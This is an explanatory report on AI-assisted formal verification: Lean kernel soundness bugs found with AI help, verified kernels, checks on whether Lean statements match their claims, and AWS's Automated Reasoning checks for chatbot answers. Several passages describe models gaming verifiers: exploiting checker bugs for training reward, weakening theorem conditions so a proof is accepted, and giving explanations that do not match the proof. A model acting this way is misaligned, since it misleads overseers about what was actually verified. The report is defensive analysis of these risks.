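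The developer Michael Denyer based Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, an add-on for coding agents, on Cherny's method. It includes this confirmation step: the agent traces each counterexample to lines of source code, checks whether the software's default settings can produce it, and tries to reproduce it. The agent also tests each property against deliberate mistakes, much as the reviewing agent did for CPython.

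### Connecting the model to the code

A translator with fixed rules can close the gap by generating the program from the formal model, or the model from the program. The translator can have bugs too, so it has to be trusted unless someone proves it correct. But as Tolmach and Klaus point out, fixing one of its rules fixes every translation that uses the rule, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time. Generating the program is easiest for new software, since an existing toolkit would need a rewrite.

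Developers can check a model against existing software without rewriting the software, by recording what it does and replaying the records against the model. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), from a company that sells software testing, introduces this technique, called trace validation, alongside AI-assisted TLA+ models of the Raft libraries from etcd and HashiCorp. Suppose the counter's log shows that A read 0, B read 0, A wrote 1 and B wrote 1. The first model allows this run, but a model that treats each increment as indivisible doesn't, so replaying the log would show that the latter is wrong. But replaying checks only recorded runs, and a log with too little detail can hide a mismatch. If the model is itself a program, developers can also run it and the software on the same random inputs and compare the results, as Andrews and Zhang did with CPython.

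The most direct solution is to verify the code itself. Kani, one of the tools in Denyer's add-on, checks Rust functions for crashes, invalid memory access and broken invariants, within limits on input size and the number of loop passes. It works on the production code, so there is no separate model to keep in sync. Slides from the Lean project (2026) describe a Google team putting Lean specifications in the comments of "unsafe" Rust code, the parts where the compiler doesn't enforce its usual memory rules. A tool called Aeneas connects the specifications to the code.

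Even then, the guarantee covers only what has been proved. In *who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes describes a crash in lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean. The proofs cover compressing and decompressing data, but not the module that reads ZIP archives. A 156-byte file whose contents are listed as several exabytes makes that module request more memory than the computer has.

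### Other ways to find the same bugs

The strongest reason to doubt that Cherny needed formal models comes from Anthropic itself. In December 2026, its researchers compared four ways of using Claude to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. None of the four used TLA+ or machine-checked proofs:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests its suspicions.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code is correct, and treats each gap in the argument as a possible bug. No proof assistant checks the argument.
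- In fuzzing, the model supplies checks for the fuzzer.
- Symbolic execution is the closest to formal verification. An engine runs the code with symbols in place of particular inputs and works out which inputs would lead down each path.

The test used 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in a database, an image library and two compression tools. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, explains that Claude Mythos 5 received the code from before the fix. It got credit if it supplied an input on which the old and fixed versions behaved differently. In the "blind" runs it had to work out which rule the code broke, and in the "informed" runs the researchers told it the rule. The researchers ran each method three times per bug.

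| Method | Found blind | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The count of 13 bugs overstates what symbolic execution contributed, because the model found them while reading the code and the engine confirmed only two. With so few bugs, the difference between code review and informal proofs is too small to rank them. Knowing the rule made a much larger difference. Informal proofs found eight bugs without it and all 21 with it, so the hard part was working out what the code was supposed to do.

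Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that Opus 5.5, the model Cherny used, found 13 of the bugs by blind code review. The model might therefore have found many of the SDK's bugs without Lean or TLA+. Antipov also notes that newer models remember some of the old bugs, which inflates their scores.

Informal proofs can also find unknown bugs. Claude used them to find more than a hundred errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before letting them run inside it. One error had been there since 2020. The checker had correctly established that an address could never be zero, but wrongly relied on this when a program compared only 32 bits of it. A nonzero 64-bit address can end in 32 zeros, so the checker could approve a program that read memory unsafely. Claude also tried to prove that Rust's safe code never touches invalid memory, and found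 a five-line program that does. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that developers who knew Rust verified the example before the researchers filed it. Informal proofs have no proof-checking kernel to reject bad arguments, so people or tests have to do that.

Other results favour more formal methods. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formally verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed, though the company was describing its own work and used an older model. Fuzzing can also do much better than it did in Anthropic's test. In Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a fuzzer rewarded for coming closer to breaking a stated invariant found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading AI agents did on two benchmarks.

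Anthropic's benchmark also leaves out the bugs for which TLA+ is most useful. A bug counted only if a particular input changed the program's output, but the lost update depends on timing, so the same input can give the right answer a thousand times before it gives a wrong one. A fairer test of Cherny's method would give Opus 5.5 the same concurrent code twice, once with formal models and once without, and count the bugs that developers could reproduce.

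## The Lean proof checker's bugs of 2026 and how they were repaired

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-assisted proof. The kernel is supposed to make mistakes in AI-written proofs harmless by rejecting them. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) had written in May, in a paper on verifying cryptographic code, that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof.

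### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a simple procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number leads to 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the conjecture false. The repository contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a short proof of `False` on July 28 and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released a repaired version the same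 day.

In Lean, `False` is a statement that has no proof, so a proof of `False` can only mean that the checker is broken. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture would not have been enough to show this, because it could in principle have been right. Anything follows from `False`, as it does from `assume false` in Dafny, so the same trick could have "proved" any theorem.

The bug was in how the kernel checked certain definitions of new types. This small example, which is harmless, has the relevant structure:

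```lean
structure Labelled (label : Nat) (α : Type) where
  value : α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Labelled 3 Tree → Tree
```

A `Labelled` value has a number in its type but stores only the field `value`, so the number is called a phantom parameter. A `Tree` is either a leaf or a node that holds a smaller labelled tree. `Tree` is a nested type because its definition uses `Tree` inside `Labelled`.

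To check a nested type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type, here roughly "a container that holds a `Tree`", and checks that instead. No field uses the label, so the 3 disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. Someone could replace the 3 with a nonsensical expression and use the accepted definition to derive a contradiction.

Ordinary Lean code can't do this, because the part of Lean that reads users' code checks the 3 first. The exploit needed metaprogramming, which is code that runs during compilation and can pass a definition straight to the kernel, so it is very unlikely that any honest proof relied on the bug. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura points out that an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

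Nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but the copy that accepted Kumar's file was a week old and had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections. A projection takes one field out of a structure, such as the first coordinate of a point, and it names the type of structure it applies to. The old copy didn't verify that name. The file had a faulty projection in the place that the official kernel never inspected. The official kernel would have caught the faulty projection anywhere else, and nanoda would have caught almost any other faulty expression in that place. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and up-to-date copies had the fix.

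Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

The exploit also worked against comparator, Lean's stricter tool for checking untrusted proofs, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Comparator still needs a kernel to check the proof. Its public website now runs nanoda by default, with daily updates.

De Moura concludes that independent checkers work, since it took two distinct bugs to get past both. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is less convinced. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. He thinks the underlying problem is that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle's older design, the programming language prevents code outside a small core from creating theorems,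 so Isabelle doesn't need to store a complete proof for later checking. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. De Moura replies that a stored proof can be checked in a separate process, out of reach of the code that produced it. This advantage matters more when the code comes from a stranger or a language model.

### The search for more bugs

Kumar's was the second kernel bug that month. On July 22, Lean's developers had fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was less serious. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that malicious code had to run in the same process as the kernel to exploit it, and such code could already cheat in cruder ways. Comparator was unaffected.

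After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. The model found more programming mistakes, which took six code changes to repair. Nanoda caught all of them, which partly answers Paulson's objection, though they were found by a deliberate search and not through a bad proof someone submitted. The developers also made the kernel check that phantom parameters behave as parameters, and added the exploit to a public set of tests for Lean checkers. De Moura published a second postmortem, about the wider search for bugs, on August 24.

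The security company Trail of Bits found another flaw, this one outside the kernel, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses the flaw to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Lean has a function that returns a piece of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean could therefore prove that the piece was empty by using the definition, and that it wasn't by running the compiled code.

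The second half of that contradiction needs `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom without the kernel checking the computation. The command `#print axioms` reveals its use. Most Lean proofs depend on no more than three standard axioms, but the fake Fermat proof had a fourth that named `native_decide`. The same command exposes unfinished proofs, because Lean records each `sorry` as an axiom. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report, and removed the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code five days after the report.

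The Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, also had a memory bug in April. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes how a request to read the largest possible number of bytes made the size calculation wrap around, so Lean reserved a buffer of only 23 bytes and then wrote past its end. Such bugs matter for proof checking because a checker written in Lean uses the same runtime.

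A security advisory published by Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura as expecting more incidents because AI models are so good at exploiting kernel bugs. But Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the July fix, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The evidence so far therefore shows that models can find such bugs, but not that they look for them when told to prove a theorem.

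### Kernels with a proof of their own

In October, Lean 4.35.0 came with a new command, `lake check`. It exports a finished proof to a file and rechecks it with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel, inside a sandbox that keeps the code from affecting the rest of the computer. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs a version of that kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, along with four other kernels. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes them:

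| Kernel | How it was made | What has been proved about it |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Written independently in Rust | Nothing |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean, closely following the official kernel | Proof expected within months |
| con-leche | Written in Lean by Claude, under Breitner's supervision | It cannot accept a contradiction |
| con-ron | Translated from con-leche into Rust by AI | It follows con-leche's checking algorithm |

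Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel in July because it copied that part of the design. De Moura says finishing Lean4lean's proof would have exposed the bug.

Breitner first had Claude build a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory while it ran, which would have certified one proof at a time. This was too slow. Con-leche instead has a single proof, also written by Claude, that covers every run.

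That proof works by giving everything in Lean a meaning in set theory. Each type corresponds to a set, and each expression of that type to a member of the set. The proof shows that such an interpretation exists for any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts. `False` corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members.

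Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library of about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, executing 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Con-leche's guarantee still depends on the official kernel, which checked con-leche's own proof. The apparent circularity would matter only if that proof happened to exploit a remaining bug in the kernel. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, but mathematicians already rely on set theory. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, offers them similar reassurance about Lean's logic. He cites a 1997 result that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. This result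 addresses only the logic, while con-leche's proof also covers the program's algorithm. The algorithm matters because a program can implement a sound logic badly, as the July bug showed.

The proof does not cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. Con-ron reduces this risk because it uses Rust's compiler and runtime instead, and the same bug is unlikely to exist in both. But con-ron does not protect against a mistake in the set-theoretic proof, since it implements the same algorithm. Nanoda has no proof, but it helps guard against such a mistake because its author wrote it separately.

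### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 17-million-line Lean library that soon became a demanding test for the new checkers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that day's checks. The exported proof was about 61.6 gigabytes unpacked. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. The official kernel, which uses one thread, had already accepted the library module by module but was still checking the export when Sutherland last updated the log.

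The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the file because they were older versions that didn't support one kind of type in the proof, not because they had found an error. The newest con-leche supported that type. The copy of lean4lean that came with Lean couldn't read the library, which used an earlier version of Lean, so Sutherland used a copy that matched the library's version. That copy accepted every module, though Sutherland had to raise a limit on the number of steps for five of them.

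De Moura says the current way of running external kernels won't scale to much larger projects. One repository already has more than 50 million lines, and some people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. At the same number of bytes per line as Alpöge's proof, their exports would take about 180 gigabytes and 3.6 terabytes, respectively. His team is working on smaller export files and on incremental checking, which would recheck only what has changed.

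### Four questions about a checked theorem

A perfect kernel would still accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. In November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, proposed four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially an AI-generated one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four for Alpöge's proof:

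| Question | Answer for the Riemann Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Yes. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Comparator and con-leche both confirmed the match |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Several independent kernels accepted it |

The statement was unusually easy to check because Mathlib already contained it. In ordinary notation, it reads:

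```
for every complex number s:
  if zeta(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, ..., and s ≠ 1,
  then the real part of s is 1/2
```

Even this statement excludes the point 1 because of how Lean works. Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined there, but a Lean function must return a value for every input.

Xena gives an example of a Lean statement that looks right and isn't. In ordinary notation, it reads:

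```
for all natural numbers a, b, c and n:
  if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ
```

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The statement still compiles, but it has no valid proof, so someone trying to prove it would discover the mistake. Statements that are too weak are more dangerous because they can be proved. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses the example √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which is true whenever a and b are at least 0. An agent could change both conditions to "at least 1" and prove the weaker result, and Lean would accept the proof.

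Mickus and Petkevičius also audited ten goals in a project to multiply whole numbers faster. The project's website marked five as proved, but two of those proofs covered only particular constants, not the full claim. In a separate session, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none advanced the open goal the model was working on.

Some statements take a long time to read. Xena cites an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The meaning of the Lean version depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is the successful proof, since a wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false.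 This argument relies on the theorem being a complete list, which an error tends to make false, so it would not work for a security property that becomes easier to prove when a definition is wrong.

Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the main theorem was checked, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume it was.

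Language models can help compare a translated statement with the original. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) counts a translation as faithful only if it compiles and two models from different companies both classify it as matching the original. Models used this way can accept bad translations and reject good ones. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of one model's positive verdicts were wrong because the statement had been weakened, while another model accepted no bad statements but only about half of the good ones.

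Checking whether the code compiles can require powerful hardware. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling also runs unknown code, which could delete files, so it should happen in a sandbox.

The third question is necessary because a large library can define its own version of a familiar name or symbol. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the community wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib, and compared that statement with what Alpöge's code proved. The kernels checked the exported file, so code hidden in the library couldn't interfere with them.

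### When the written argument is different

A paper often comes with both a proof in ordinary prose and a proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the Lean proof can be valid while the prose is wrong. They gave ChatGPT this argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1:

```
x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0
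```

The factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the claim does follow from it. When ChatGPT was asked to translate the argument into Lean, it found the correct factorization and used it to prove the theorem. Lean accepted the proof, but the written argument still contained the error.

Lean doesn't check whether a formal proof follows the argument of the written proof it translates. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, whereas a faithful translation would have to follow the prose sentence by sentence. *FaithSieve* (2026) runs into the same problem when using Lean to grade written proofs, because a strong enough prover can work around an error in the original instead of exposing it.

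Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function using four further derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean theorem uses five, so it is weaker. For another estimate, both the bound and the method differ.

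These findings concern translation and don't refute the Navier–Stokes theorem, which Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The Lean proof uses its own, weaker estimate, so the theorem doesn't depend on the stronger one in the paper. But another mathematician might cite the stronger estimate, believing that Lean had checked it.

They also argue that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is even harder than deciding whether a program halts. People can still check a particular paper, just as they can verify particular programs despite Rice's theorem. In practice the difficulty is the amount of text. Hales notes that the proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines, whereas Anthropic's system wrote its 13 million lines on Fermat's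 Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Rewards and release gates

A model is more likely to exploit a bug in a checker during training than in ordinary use. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a bug that makes the checker accept anything. Over the roughly 200,000 verifier calls in Tan's first training run, the chance of at least one attempt finding such a bug would be about 18%. The model would get the full reward for that attempt, and training would make it more likely to exploit the bug again. Breitner's observation that agents haven't exploited Lean unprompted is therefore less reassuring for a model that has trained against Lean for months.

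The repairs suggest running the model's code in a sandbox during training and using a separate process to check the exported proof, compare the theorem with a trusted copy and allow only the standard axioms. Con-leche is fast enough to check every attempt, and the slower kernels could check a sample. Any disagreement between kernels would be a reason to stop and investigate. These measures do not prevent the specification hacking that Tan found.

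A company that requires a proof before releasing software has more time per proof and can run every kernel. It needs to decide in advance what to do if a kernel declines to check a proof, as happened when con-leche and con-ron were given the Riemann proof. Treating that result as a pass lets an unchecked proof through, while treating it as a failure may block a correct one. The Openwall advisory adds that a bad proof can arrive through someone else's package, like other malicious code. After a kernel fix, a company therefore has to recheck the proofs it already accepted, including those in the libraries it uses.

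If the model also has to explain its proof, the explanation needs a separate check. A reward based only on whether Lean accepts the proof gives the model no incentive to explain it accurately, so a reviewer who reads the explanation instead of the Lean code may be approving a different proof.

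## Checking a chatbot's answers against written rules: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Since August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold a service that translates a company's written rules and its chatbot's answers into logic, so a solver can check the answers against the rules. AWS recommends it especially for regulated industries, where a wrong answer about a loan or a refund can have legal consequences (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). The rules serve as the specification for checking an answer instead of a program.

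### From a handbook to logical rules

The company first uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. The service splits it into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and logical rules, as An, Bayless and colleagues explain in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The service then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing and combines the rules into a single policy.

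Suppose a handbook grants parental leave to full-time employees with at least 12 months' service, and to nobody else. This policy adapts an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*:

```
isFullTime                 true or false
tenureMonths               complete months of service
eligibleForParentalLeave   true or false

Rule 1: if isFullTime and tenureMonths >= 12,
        then eligibleForParentalLeave
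Rule 2: if eligibleForParentalLeave,
        then isFullTime and tenureMonths >= 12
```

AWS's version has only a rule like the first, which is enough to approve leave for a full-time employee with 18 months' service, but not to reject it for a part-timer, who might still qualify in some way the policy doesn't mention.

The language model can misread the document, so AWS tells customers to review the policy before using it. AWS's *Address failed automated reasoning tests* describes a policy that approved leave for an employee with 8 months' service. The document required at least a year, but the rule had left out length of service. Smaller mistakes are easier to miss. In AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, a comment describes a rule for employees with "12+ months", but the formula below it requires `tenureMonths > 12`, which excludes someone with exactly 12.

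Reviewers can check the rules without reading formal logic, because the service can display each one in a fixed "if … then" template and links it to the sentences that support it. A solver can also generate scenarios that the policy allows, such as a full-time employee who is eligible after 8 months, which a personnel manager would recognize as wrong. Longer documents give reviewers more to check, though. When An and colleagues ran the service on 274 pages, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

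### Three answers about parental leave

When an employee asks the chatbot a question, language models translate the question and the answer into premises, which the service takes as given, and claims, which it checks. The solver then tests whether the claim could be false while the rules and premises are true, and whether the claim could be true along with them. In each case below, the chatbot has answered, "Yes, you are eligible."

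| What the employee said | Could the claim be false? | Could it be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months' service | No | Yes | Valid |
| Part-time, 3 years' service | Yes | No | Invalid |
| Full-time, length of service not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |

For the first employee, the solver receives the two rules, the premises `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the negated claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = false`. Rule 1 makes the employee eligible, which contradicts the negated claim. The solver returns "unsat", so the answer follows from the rules.

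For the part-timer, the claim itself leads to a contradiction, because Rule 2 allows leave only for full-time employees. The third answer would be correct after 12 months of employment but incorrect after 11, so the service returns one scenario where the answer is correct and one where it is incorrect, to show what information is missing.

If the employee claims to be both full-time and part-time, neither test can succeed, because no situation makes the premises true. The verdict is then "impossible". The service checks for this first because it would otherwise approve any answer, just as Dafny accepts any claim after `assume false`. Contradictory rules in the policy can also cause this verdict.

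The service can return three more verdicts when it doesn't get as far as a logical result:

- "Translation ambiguous" means that the language models disagreed about what the text meant.
- "No translations" means that some or all of the text didn't match any variable in the policy.
- "Too complex" means that the text or the logic exceeded the service's limits.

A person can apply the parental leave rule without a solver, but rules that interact are harder. In An and colleagues' example, a senior has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot answers that this isn't enough. The visitor can pay in the ordinary way or buy discounted credits, which reduce the senior discount from 40% to 25%:

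```
Without credits
  $50 × 0.75            = $37.50     low-season price
  $37.50 × 0.60 + $10   = $32.50     senior discount and fee
  $32.50 × 1.10         = $35.75     with tax

With 15 credits, worth $15 but bought for $9
  $37.50 × 0.75 + $10   = $38.125    smaller discount and fee
  $38.125 − $15 + $9    = $32.125    credits replace cash
  $32.125 × 1.10        = $35.34     with tax
```

The visitor can get in with credits. The solver found this counterexample, but two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

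### What the application does with a verdict

The service only reports its findings, and the customer's application decides whether to show, rewrite or block the answer. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends showing valid answers and sending invalid ones back to the chatbot's model with the rules they break. For a satisfiable answer, the application can ask the user for the missing fact or have the model add the missing condition. "Yes, if you have at least 12 months' service" would be valid for a full-time employee, because the check treats the condition as a premise. AWS suggests a limit of two to five rewrites. When An and colleagues tested rewriting on policies from six businesses, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds.

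Treating parts of the answer as premises also risks approving answers based on false claims. Suppose an employee has worked at a company for 8 months but doesn't say so, and the chatbot replies, "Since you've been here for over a year, you're eligible." The service may treat the first half as a premise, as it does with a similar sentence in An and colleagues' paper, and approve the answer because the conclusion follows, without checking whether the premise is true. An application with access to personnel records could check the premises against them before showing the answer.

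Some ways of calling the service check only the text that the developer has marked. If no text is marked, the request still succeeds but nothing is checked, and the only sign of this is a usage count of zero.

### Where the solver's certainty stops

AWS's documentation describes the solver's step as mathematically sound, provided the translation is correct. Suppose a full-time employee says they have worked there for 2 years. The translation should set `tenureMonths` to 24, but if the variable's description doesn't mention months, a language model may set it to 2. The solver's logic would still be valid, but it would conclude from Rule 2 that the employee isn't eligible, so it would reject a correct "yes" and approve an incorrect "no".

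To catch such errors, the service has several language models translate the same text. An and colleagues used three. A solver compares what the translations mean, so two models can word a condition differently and still agree. If two models write 24 and one writes 2, the first reading gets a confidence score of 2/3 and the second gets 1/3. The customer chooses how high the score must be. Under the strictest setting, which the researchers used by default, all three models must agree, so the service would label this text "translation ambiguous".

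Agreement among the models makes a translation more likely to be right, but they all read the same variable descriptions and can make the same mistake. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) tested majority voting on 20 security requirements. Expert judges rated the chosen formula unsafe for five of them, meaning that enforcing it could allow something the requirement forbids. The test used majority votes on cloud security rules, whereas AWS's strictest setting for chatbots requires unanimity, so the error rate there may differ.

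Acar and Goldweber's alternative doesn't need an exact translation. A formula for approving leave only has to be strict enough that it never approves anyone whom the handbook excludes. Requiring `tenureMonths > 12` meets this condition, though it isn't exactly the handbook's rule. A solver orders the candidate formulas from strict to loose, and a language model then decides, one step at a time, whether the extra cases that a looser formula allows still meet the requirement. Wrongly rejecting those cases stops the search early at a formula that is safe but stricter than necessary, while wrongly accepting them can make the result unsafe.

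This method chose a safe formula for all 20 requirements. On another 152, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices. There may be more, because they inspected only the cases that another language model had flagged. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tests translations by translating them back. It advises against using a translation in safety-critical work without an expert's review, even when the translation passes.

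### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" when it launched the service, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. The closest match in An and colleagues' paper is a score of 99.4% for what they call soundness:

```
soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)
          = 1 − 10/1,689
          ≈ 99.4%
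```

The researchers ran the service three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies. The answer was correct in 377 pairs. In the other 186, the answer was wrong, incomplete or contradictory, or the question could not be answered from the documents. The researchers made most of these 186 pairs by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition. Nobody reviewed the policies that the service extracted.

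Soundness counts every decision, including those where the service withholds approval. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67% on this data. The researchers acknowledge that the measure rewards withholding approval, so they also report that the service approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Its accuracy, as usually defined by the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

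An approval is evidence that an answer is right. A third of the answers in the test were bad, but only 10 of the 179 approvals were wrong, about one in 18. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and the checks had the same error rates, about one approval in 160 would be wrong.

The test also shows the price of requiring agreement:

| Method | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
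| One translation | 27 | 28.0% |
| Two of three translations agree | 14 | 16.9% |
| All three translations agree | 10 | 14.9% |
| One language model as judge, no solver | 35 | 35.4% |
| Three language-model judges agree, no solver | 30 | 32.4% |

Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using just one, removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. With a single translation, about one in 13 of the service's approvals was wrong, which made it about as reliable as the judges. So on this test, using a solver didn't by itself make approvals more trustworthy. The improvement came from comparing translations, and requiring agreement among the judges helped much less.

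Human review of the rules may be a better way to improve the results. After reviewers spent several person-hours revising an airline's refund policy, the checks approved 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the test had only 62 items, and the reviewers had used some of them while revising the policy.

All these figures come from a team of mostly AWS researchers. Their extended dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the main test exactly. The team also cautions that its altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make in practice.

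### Delay, price and upkeep

An and colleagues report that a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. AWS's *Prove It, Part 3*, a guide for startups, says the rewriting loop takes milliseconds, which can't be right if every round includes a check. An answer that needs three rewrites goes through four checks, which would take 20 to 60 seconds, plus the model's rewriting time. The application also can't display the answer word by word as the model writes it, because the service checks only complete answers.

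AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that customers pay for each check whatever the result, so checking a rewritten answer costs extra. AWS bills by the length of the text, in units of up to 1,000 characters. Its European price list, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, lists a price of about €0.17 per 1,000 units for a related filter that compares answers with source documents, but no price for Automated Reasoning checks.

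The service handles only US English. A source document can have up to 50,000 characters, so customers have to split longer ones and merge the resulting rules. The launch announcement gave a much higher limit of 122,880 tokens, or about 100 pages.

The startup guide's promise of a working policy within 30 minutes is too optimistic, since the airline policy took several hours to review. The guide is also too optimistic in saying that a company's documents and its AI's behaviour then "cannot fall out of sync", because AWS recommends that a live application use a fixed version of the policy. If the company raises the service requirement from 12 months to 18, the check will keep approving employees with 12 months until someone updates, reviews and redeploys the policy.

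Exceptions often cause trouble because all the rules in a policy apply at once. The airline's document ruled out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage allowed refunds in cases such as denied boarding. The service extracted two rules that contradicted each other, so an answer about denied boarding came back as "impossible". To fix this, someone has to write the exception into the general rule. In June 2026, AWS introduced tools that automate part of this work (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026), but the customer still has to know which verdict is right.

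### Certifying only the computation around the model

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, May 2026) proposes leaving the meaning of the answer to language models and using Lean to certify only the calculations that software performs on their judgments.

For a chatbot that looks up documents, a model splits each answer into separate claims and rates how far the documents support or contradict each one. They may do both or neither. The software adds up the weights of the contradicted claims, including any that are also supported, and blocks the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. Lean checks a proof that the software applied this rule correctly.

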